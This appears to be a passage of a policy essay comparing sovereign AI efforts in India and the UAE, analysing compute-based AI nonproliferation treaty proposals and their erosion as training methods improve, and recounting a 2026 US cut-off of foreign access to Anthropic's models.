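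The mission's newest models have the same focus. On November 26, 2026, the government launched Chariot-1, from one of the first four teams it had selected. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a method that represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 shared letters, so a model can recognise similar words across languages written in different scripts. Developers usually design tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, mainly for English, so a sentence in an Indian language takes more tokens and costs more to process. The Chariot team reports that its method needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's tokeniser and performs 5–8% better in Indian languages for the same compute, with no loss in English or code.

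This is useful research that the leading laboratories have less reason to do, and it does not need a huge cluster. It gets slightly more out of a given amount of compute in Hindi or Tamil, but it would not come close to making up for a thousandfold difference in training compute.

### Chinese models on Indian chips

On November 16, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models for businesses on chips in India. Six of the eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own (Bordoloi, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, 2026). The models include DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro (Business Standard, *Explained*, 2026). The next day, Business Standard reported that Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned about dependence on foreign AI (*Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

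Many Indians were angry, as Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reported, because Sarvam was the best-known company in India's push for AI independence. It had also received public support, and Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the state would take its stake in return for subsidised compute. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, a 1-2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. For comparison, South Korea is giving each of its remaining teams about $30 million worth of chips for six months.

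The government denied any misuse of its support, and Sarvam said the service runs on chips it bought with private money, according to the Hindi newspaper report *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (Amar Ujala, 2026). Bordoloi defended the decision, arguing that income from running other people's models could pay for research. In *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blamed government policy more than Sarvam. They argued that India was backing a few chosen companies without building the industry they need around them.

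Raghavan's warning and Sarvam's product conflict less than they appear to. Token Factory gives Indian businesses the same kind of control that Mistral gives its customers with Zhipu's model, and leaves them just as dependent on Chinese companies for the next version.

### Falcon and K2 Think

The UAE started earlier than India and at first trained much larger models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It had trained the model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. The model uses all 180 billion parameters for every token, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

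That is slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later. Falcon 180B briefly led Hugging Face's ranking of open models, and Hugging Face staff placed it somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It was much weaker than V3, which was better than GPT-4. Part of the difference is progress that everyone shared in those fifteen months, but DeepSeek's design and data also mattered a great deal.

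The institute then turned to smaller models. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, had only 10 billion parameters. The institute trained the early versions of Falcon mainly on English and other European languages, although The National described Falcon as an Arabic-language effort. Jais, a separate model from the Emirati technology group G42 and its partners, was bilingual in Arabic and English from the start.

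The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 then released K2 Think in September 2025, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that they said rivalled much larger ones. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, one of the models into which DeepSeek had distilled R1.

Researchers at ETH Zurich examined the claims within days and rejected them. They found that about half the problems in one of the mathematics tests were also in K2 Think's training data. The developers had also used the best of several answers from K2 Think, selected with help from a second model, while allowing rival models only one attempt. The university has since released a second version built on its own base model instead of Alibaba's. Nothing suggests that any of these models has been near the frontier.

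### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE is now investing most heavily in data centres. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with G42 leading the construction (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, should cost $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts are due in 2026.

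Even those 200 megawatts would be enough for a frontier training run. If the site packs as much computing power into each megawatt as Amazon's does at New Carlisle, it will hold the equivalent of 135,000 H100s. Running for six months at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could perform:

135,000 chips × 182.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is close to the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. No other middle power will have anything like it so soon. Mistral hopes to have 200 megawatts by the end of 2027.

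But the partners have other plans for the site. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said it would connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models, which are currently built in other countries. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, sees AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Jim Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). The UAE is becoming a very large host and customer for American AI.

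### The conditions on the chips

The UAE had to make political concessions to get this far. In return for Nvidia's chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In November 2025, the US Commerce Department let G42 buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, two and a half times as many as Mistral bought for its site near Paris.

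A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, made access easier for some buyers. The text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moves the UAE into a more favoured group of countries but keeps the licence requirement for AI chips, with these exceptions:

| Buyer in the UAE | Can it import AI chips without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Yes |
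| Approved American companies and their subsidiaries | Yes |
| Two Emirati AI companies | Yes, but they must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again |
| The investment company MGX | No, but the department intends to review its applications favourably |
| Others, including state-owned companies and government contractors | No, unless the department approves them |

The two Emirati companies are apparently G42 and Core42, which Varghese names as beneficiaries, along with MGX, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not define "become US companies". The phrase could mean anything from moving a headquarters to selling a majority of the shares.

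Access to chips on these terms is an odd basis for a sovereign AI programme. If G42 stays Emirati, it will have to ask Washington for access again in less than a year. It can keep its automatic access by ceasing to be Emirati, but a frontier model that it trained after that would arguably be American. The exemption for government agencies excludes organisations that depend on government grants, so the university behind K2 Think may still need a licence.

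Some critics think even this is too generous because they fear the UAE could rent the computing power to China (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). The rule keeps other restrictions on end users, but rentals are harder to police than chip shipments, as the Chinese developers' use of overseas chips showed.

War also threatens the UAE's data centres. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources said the UAE now plans to spread most of the campus across the country, put some of it underground and add air defences. The first phase should go ahead roughly as planned, and G42 says work is on schedule. Dispersing the campus would make it safer but less convenient for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

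### Carnegie's verdict on self-sufficiency

In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, which compares the two countries. Joshi (2026) concludes that full AI sovereignty is out of reach for even the most capable middle powers. India's 38,000 chips all came from American firms, and it also relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing. The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. It tried to work with both the United States and China until the Biden administration restricted its chip imports in 2023 because of its Chinese ties. In Joshi's view, it then came to depend on the United States instead of China.

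Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds its own strengths in some areas and forms partnerships for the rest. Wyckoff, Kyosovska and colleagues (2026) had proposed the same idea in February, warning that sovereign AI could otherwise lead to protectionism and wasted public investment. Joshi's main example is a supercomputer that G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras have agreed to build in India. The UAE will pay for it, and it will operate under Indian law. Its planned speed of 8 exaflops (8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) would match that of about 8,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

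The partnership gives India more compute, but it does not make either country less dependent on the United States, because the chips are American and both countries still need Washington's permission to obtain them.

Joshi's verdict is right, but it relies on a very demanding definition of sovereign AI as the ability to design, develop and govern AI with domestic infrastructure, data and talent. The United States would fail a strict version of that test because it depends on Taiwan to make its best chips, yet OpenAI builds frontier models with those chips. So the dependence Joshi documents does not by itself rule out an Indian or Emirati frontier model.

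Both governments could achieve their main goals while staying years behind the frontier in their own models. India wants AI that works in its own languages and that foreigners cannot switch off. Sarvam's models already do this to some extent, and Joshi reports that patients in rural areas use them to get medical advice through WhatsApp. The UAE wants income after oil and reliable access to the best models. Joshi argues that its investments in the United States work as a kind of insurance, because they give the US government a reason to keep supplying chips. But Vaishnaw invited comparison with DeepSeek by promising models just as it was making headlines, and by that tougher standard India has fallen well short.

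### Compute, people or permission

India most obviously lacks enough compute in one place. More money would help, and so would giving fewer developers more chips each, as South Korea has done.

It is harder to tell whether India also lacks the right people. ANI's report cites rankings that place India third in the world for AI competitiveness and second for contributions to AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Neither ranking measures how many people can keep thousands of chips working efficiently on one model. DeepSeek needed only about 150 staff, but they were exceptional. People mostly learn this work by doing it on big clusters, so until an Indian team gets one, outsiders will find it hard to tell a shortage of experience from a shortage of chips.

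The UAE's experience is better evidence that people matter. When it trained Falcon 180B, the UAE had enough money and compute to match V3's training run but lacked DeepSeek's methods. It could now copy many of those methods, and it can afford to hire almost anyone. US permission to buy advanced chips is the more serious constraint for a country that wants to train at the frontier, because money cannot replace it. The US government decides who in the UAE may receive the chips, and it can change that decision before the next generation of chips arrives.

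## Compute limits as the basis of an AI nonproliferation agreement

The US government can limit how much AI the UAE builds because it decides how many chips the UAE receives. Most proposals for an international agreement to limit AI also rely on controlling compute, by restricting either who may buy chips or how large a training run may be. DeepSeek V3 is a good test of both approaches because it came close to the best models of its time with relatively little compute. A rule that would have allowed V3 would probably not stop a middle power from building models that trail the frontier.

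### Why compute is the usual lever

AI developers need compute, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms, but compute requires physical chips that very few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) lists the bottlenecks: Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

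AI chip production depends on fewer suppliers than nuclear technology does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, while each type of equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59. The most advanced AI chips are also only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would hardly affect phones or cars. These chips go out of date within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile.

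Inspectors can also apply a compute limit before a model exists, because developers have to plan the compute in advance. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities until it has been trained. But compute is a weaker proxy for capability than *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests. The paper states that the correlation between training compute and benchmark scores is over 95%, but in the regression on 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores.

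The usual model for an AI nonproliferation agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear facilities. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Members may not export nuclear material to states that fail to meet the IAEA's standards, so a state that wants nuclear power has a reason to accept inspection. An AI agreement based on this model would control chips instead of uranium.

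### Limits on who gets chips

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Sellers would need licences that identify the buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. New firmware could roughly locate a chip by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut it down if it was in the wrong country.

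The strategy sets no comparable limit for the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to restrain them instead. If one side seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, the other would hack its data centres or, in an extreme case, bomb them. A state that lets rivals inspect its projects gets some protection from such attacks. The strategy makes no specific offer to middle powers, although they too benefit if terrorists can't get powerful AI.

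None of this would have stopped V3, because DeepSeek was a legitimate company in a superpower. Hendrycks and colleagues do suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models as skilled as an expert virologist, but the ban would depend on a model's abilities, so V3's small training budget would have been irrelevant.

The Biden administration came closer to a worldwide system of chip limits with its AI Diffusion Framework, issued on January 13, 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. The framework required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, with some exceptions, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including France and South Korea, were exempt from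 the restrictions. About 120 countries, including India and the UAE, faced caps. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips.

The caps counted total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A country therefore could not exceed the computing power its cap allowed by buying fewer but faster chips. However, a data-centre operator that met American standards for cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains could get its own allocation, which did not count against the country's, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

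The framework offered chips in return for security, much as the NPT offers nuclear technology in return for inspection. But it was an American regulation rather than a treaty, and the capped countries had not agreed to it. BIS did not tell them what their caps would be in later years.

A developer in a capped country could still have trained V3. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations, describes an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million units of processing performance per calendar year. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the exception covered about 1,700 H100s. That many chips could have finished V3's main run in 65 days instead of 54. The framework also restricted exports of model weights, but only for the most advanced closed models, so it would not have stopped anyone from sharing an open model like V3.

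The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with it. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Washington later set terms with the UAE individually instead.

### Limits on the size of a training run

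Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes regulating large training runs and rewarding cooperation with access to chips. Developers would have to report any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, assess its risks and perhaps get approval before starting. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards and check that countries enforced them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, only countries that passed could import large numbers of advanced chips. They would also get help with research and a share in the benefits of frontier AI. Countries could still develop frontier AI if they accepted oversight of it.

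Belfield expected frontier training to become so expensive that regulators would only have to deal with five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The reporting threshold would rise over time so that it still covered only a few models. V3 used about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so DeepSeek would not have had to report it. China might not have joined the agency anyway, since Belfield thought it was more likely to consist of US allies.

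Belfield finished the paper in September 2024, three months before V3's release, although it didn't come out online until July 2025. Belfield warned that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the whole scheme, and that denying countries chips encourages them to find methods that need less compute. Both warnings fit DeepSeek well.

If it had been in force, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley would have banned DeepSeek's V3 model. The researchers want to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to make it safe. They think it could cause human extinction, so their treaty applies to every country, including the United States and China.

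| What the MIRI draft limits | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| New training runs | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve |
| Further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Groups of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Members could continue to buy AI chips, use them under supervision and run existing models. They could also apply for exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Countries that stayed out would get no chips. If they tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

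V3's main training run used more than three times the compute limit. DeepSeek could not have stayed under the limit by using 8-bit arithmetic, because the draft counts every operation in full, regardless of precision.

R1 would have been a closer case. If its chips worked at the same rate as V3's, the 41,000 GPU-hours of its main training stages come to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the limit for further training of an existing model. R1-Zero's 101,000 hours come to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly over the limit. Both figures are probably too high, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while a model is writing answers. If V3's base model had existed before the treaty, inspectors could have approved something very like R1, as long as its methods were on the treaty's list of permitted techniques.

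Detecting a run the size of V3 is also harder than banning it. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. V3's cluster is between the last two sizes. A well-known company like DeepSeek would have inspectors in its data centres, but a secret state project of that size might go unnoticed.

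Other writers have chosen thresholds in the same range. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several, including one by Bilge that would reserve runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Under that plan, only the joint laboratory could have trained V3. The idea of limiting compute by treaty predates V3. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a global moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

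How much an agreement would restrict middle powers depends heavily on its compute threshold. At 10²⁶ FLOP, none of the French, Indian or Emirati models with known or estimated compute would have needed scrutiny. At 10²⁴, Mistral Large 4 and Falcon 180B would have been illegal, and Sarvam 105B, at about 7 × 10²³, would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

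Suppose a training run that costs $1 billion today produces a dangerous model, so a treaty bans all runs that use at least that much compute. "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" calculates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability level falls about 3.9-fold a year. Better methods cut the cost 2.8-fold, and cheaper chips cut it about another 1.4-fold.

The last column of the table shows the case where a small developer's methods improve more slowly, by 1.4-fold a year, so its costs fall only about 2-fold.

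| Years after the treaty | Compute needed, as a share of the threshold | Cost of the dangerous model | Cost for a developer with slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | 36% | $255 million | $510 million |
| 2 | 13% | $65 million | $260 million |
| 3 | 5% | $17 million | $133 million |

The threshold is set in FLOP, so cheaper chips do not weaken it directly, although they let more developers afford a given training run. Better methods do weaken it, because after a year anyone with the latest methods can legally train the dangerous model with 36% of the threshold's compute. After three years, that run costs $17 million, about as much as renting the chips that trained Mistral Large 4.

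With slower progress, the cost takes six years instead of three to fall to $17 million. But the run still becomes legal in the first year, because by then it needs only 71% of the compute the threshold allows.

The slower rate matters more if the treaty has a safety margin. If negotiators set the threshold at a tenth of the compute that the dangerous model needs, the margin lasts just over two years when methods improve 2.8-fold a year, and nearly seven years when they improve 1.4-fold a year.

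Nobody has measured the rate for small developers, so 1.4 is only an illustration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that several of the most important inventions help more at large scale. This finding supports a slower rate for small developers but doesn't quantify it. States may not be small enough for the slower rate to apply, since $17 million buys about three times V3's compute. Progress could also be faster. If Ho is right that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the $1 billion run would cost about $5 million after two years.

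The comparison with nuclear weapons works least well here. Physics sets a minimum on the uranium needed for a simple bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues point out that much more efficient training methods probably exist, since humans learn from far less data than current models do.

They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, close to the rate in the example. At that rate, their limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters would soon be too generous. A cluster of that size costs about $500,000, and by their figures it would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run the size of V3's would take more than six years. After three more years at the assumed rate, training a model as good as V3 would take a twenty-seventh of the compute, and the same 16 chips could do it in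 about three months.

Pilz and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. They thought that overseeing the largest developers would help with the most severe risks, but only for a time, and that governments should use that time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

### Lowering the threshold

To contain a fixed capability, an agreement has to lower its compute threshold as methods improve. Belfield's threshold would rise instead, because it is meant to cover only the largest models at the time. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it leaves increasingly capable models without scrutiny.

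Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so any lasting cut to a threshold would need both to agree, probably against the wishes of their own AI companies.

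Lower thresholds also affect more harmless work. If the ban's threshold started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell threefold a year, the ban would cover a run the size of Sarvam 105B after four months. The threshold would reach 10²² FLOP after a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can finish a run of that size in about a week, and at first nobody would have to report it. A state that signed the treaty believing it could still train modest models in its own languages would soon lose that right, unless it got an exemption.

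Meanwhile, enforcement would get harder because inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think this may become quite difficult below 100 chips. If progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

### Controlling chips instead of runs

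Governments could instead limit how many chips each country or company has, which would restrict experiments as well as final training runs. DeepSeek and its parent company may have had about 25 times as many chips as they used for V3, and a limit on the size of individual training runs would not have affected most of their experiments.

Belfield suggests starting with a registry of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the largest American cloud providers, would be enough to start it. Whoever last had a missing chip would be responsible for it. Later chips could also have limits on how many other chips they can connect to, or require regular renewal of a digital permit.

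These features are not ready for use against a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years. Until then, a strict treaty would need inspectors in the data centres, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

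A treaty also has to let countries use AI while stopping them from training it. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training requires much more communication between chips than running a finished model. Reinforcement learning may make this less reliable, because much of the work in training a model like R1 is generating answers, which is much like ordinary use.

For a middle power, the biggest drawback may be the loss of control. The MIRI draft allows for mechanisms that would let the executive council remotely disable chips whose use it could not verify. France and India are building national AI partly because they worry that foreigners could cut off their access, and these mechanisms would give two foreign governments that power.

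Chip limits also encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, as Belfield acknowledges. Like limits on training runs, they weaken as developers learn to train the same model with fewer operations. This is true even of a cap set in units of processing performance, which faster chips do not loosen.

### Protecting methods and weights

Another reply is to stop the methods and the finished models from spreading, because no compute limit stops a country from downloading an open-weight model. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, which the draft treaty would not recall. It only limits how much anyone can train them further.

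Closed models are easier to protect, but they are not fully secure. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies can defend their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but consider it implausible to keep out a superpower's spies. Doing so would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They write that Chinese citizens make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

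Methods are even harder to keep secret than weights, because an important idea may be short enough to explain in conversation. Scher expects secrecy to delay outsiders at first by limiting them to what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Secrecy would not stop them from making their own discoveries.

Secrecy would hurt middle powers in particular. Sarvam and Mistral both built on published methods, and many countries' best hope of controlling their own AI is to run open models on their own computers. A narrow ban, such as the one on expert virologist models, would still allow most of this, but a general ban on publishing weights and methods would take away much of what DeepSeek gave other developers.

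### Restricting research itself

The MIRI draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many small sites that inspectors might miss. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but think a compute limit would fail without it. Besides the steady threefold yearly gain, they worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at that rate.

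Compute limits are hard to enforce on research because it can require very little equipment. Scher's 2026 paper cites work by Peter Barnett showing that developers could have found about half of the inventions behind V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Inventions that only prove their value at large scale are easier to police, because testing them takes a bigger and more visible data centre.

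Scher lists 28 ways to check that countries obey research limits and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most useful for finding secret projects. As a precedent, the US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. At known AI companies, AI systems could read the code and flag forbidden experiments. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret laboratory could not use its discoveries on a monitored cluster.

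The number of people involved may be manageable. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant to the frontier. Scher informally guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold safety margin would last about 21 years instead of two. Progress might slow less, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

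Enforcement would greatly restrict ordinary freedoms. Officials might monitor where AI researchers work, interview them about their projects and inspect their computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for surveillance or political repression, or could suppress legitimate research by mistake. American courts have never settled whether the government may declare private research secret from the moment of discovery, as US law does for nuclear weapons research.

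One of Scher's suggestions is that a treaty might limit code to 5% of models' training data, to prevent them from becoming good enough to do AI research. This would directly hurt companies like Mistral, because coding is Mistral Large 4's greatest strength.

AI that can do research would also make secret projects much harder to find. Today, such a project needs both experts and chips, and the experts can talk to inspectors or become whistleblowers. Once AI systems can do the experts' work, a government would need only the model weights and a secret data centre.

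## Which states could be asked to forgo frontier AI

The states that could most easily sign an agreement limiting compute are the ones whose signatures would matter least. If India promised never to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would give up very little, because its best-known model used less than a hundredth of that. The promise would also make other countries hardly any safer. South Korea is about to raise some $12 billion in public and private money to get close to the frontier, so its promise would do more for other countries' safety, but its government would want a lot in return.

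Belfield's scheme avoids part of this problem because it lets countries develop frontier AI under oversight. A nonproliferation bargain does not.

### Nine governments compared

A pledge to forgo frontier AI is useful mainly when the state making it could otherwise stay close to the frontier, say less than about a year behind, alone or with partners. A state's consent matters less if another government could stop it anyway by cutting off its chips. A state that supplies something chipmakers need is harder to pressure and can ask for more in return. Every state would also need to gain enough from the agreement to accept it.

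The table applies these tests to nine governments. The lags and gains are judgements, and a reasonable person could fill in several cells differently.

| | Could it follow at a short lag? (judgement) | Could Washington cut off its chips? | Its part in the chip supply chain | What it might gain by accepting (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Perhaps; its best model was nearly a year behind in August | Yes, at a cost to American chipmakers | High-bandwidth memory | Assured access to American models, and billions saved |
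| France | Perhaps for now, but its lag will probably lengthen unless it has partners | Yes | Little | Assured access, though it would have to restrain Mistral |
| Japan | Not yet; possibly around 2028 | Yes, at a cost to American chipmakers | Wafers, materials, production equipment | Assured access to general models while it specialises in robots |
| UAE | It will have the compute, but its developers are unproven | Yes, easily | Little | A reliable supply of chips |
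| United Kingdom | Not alone; it has researchers but too little compute | Yes | Some chip design | Early access and a role in testing models |
| Canada | Not alone | Yes | Little | Early access |
| India | Not soon | Yes | Little | More chips, and strong models running on Indian soil |
| Netherlands | Only as part of a European project | Yes, but chipmakers need its machines | The only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Little, since it has no frontier project to give up |
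| Taiwan | Not soon | Only in part; it makes the chips, to American designs | About 90% of the most advanced processors | Military protection more than anything to do with AI |

All nine rely on Nvidia, so Washington could hurt any of them, but hurting some would be riskier than hurting others. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists the chip-printing systems, optics, wafers, memory and production equipment that American technology companies buy from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

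South Korea and France are the clearest candidates for a pledge to forgo frontier AI that would both require a sacrifice and achieve something. The pledge would be more awkward domestically for France, because its government would have to restrict Mistral, a private company.

Japan is easy to underrate because it has no language model as well known as Mistral's. But 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a Japanese project that plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If those chips were no faster than the B200s in South Korea's competition, six months of training on all of them would come to:

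27,500 chips × 182.5 days × 86,400 seconds × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about four times the threshold for a frontier developer. Noetra wants the chips for models that control robots and factories. It expects its first large model around fiscal year 2028, by which time frontier models will be more advanced. The same chips could still train a general-purpose model, so a treaty with a compute threshold would have to account for Japan.

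The UAE already accepts American conditions in return for chips, although it has not promised to stop training models. According to Chatham House, a state that aligns itself with a superpower in this way gains advanced technology quickly without the cost of developing it, but has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change.

The Wired-Gov commentary *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that neither Britain nor Canada will win the race for ever larger models. If the two governments agree, they would give up little by pledging to forgo frontier AI. But Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, so a British pledge that covered all work on British soil would also restrict an American frontier developer.

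The Netherlands and Taiwan could contribute more by enforcing an agreement than by forgoing frontier AI themselves. An agreement could work without a Dutch promise not to train a frontier model, but it would be much weaker if the Netherlands sold chip-printing machines to countries that had refused to sign.

Most of these governments would also need new laws to keep such a promise. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty AI middle powers and found that only the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

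### The cut-off of June 2026

The obvious offer to a state that gives up building frontier AI is access to frontier AI built by others. In June 2026, foreign governments learned that they could lose such access quickly.

Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Claude Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government cut them off, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company now needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards.

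Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gives the administration's reasons. Another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (bypass its safeguards). Anthropic had already refused officials' request to pause the release. One official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

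The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The administration also seems to have pressured OpenAI into holding back GPT-5.6.

Days later, the G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026), the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would get round the American block.

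On June 26, Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos to what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). But these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic promised to give federal agencies its future frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that only selected American organisations had it, and that Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for others.

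### What a promise of access is worth

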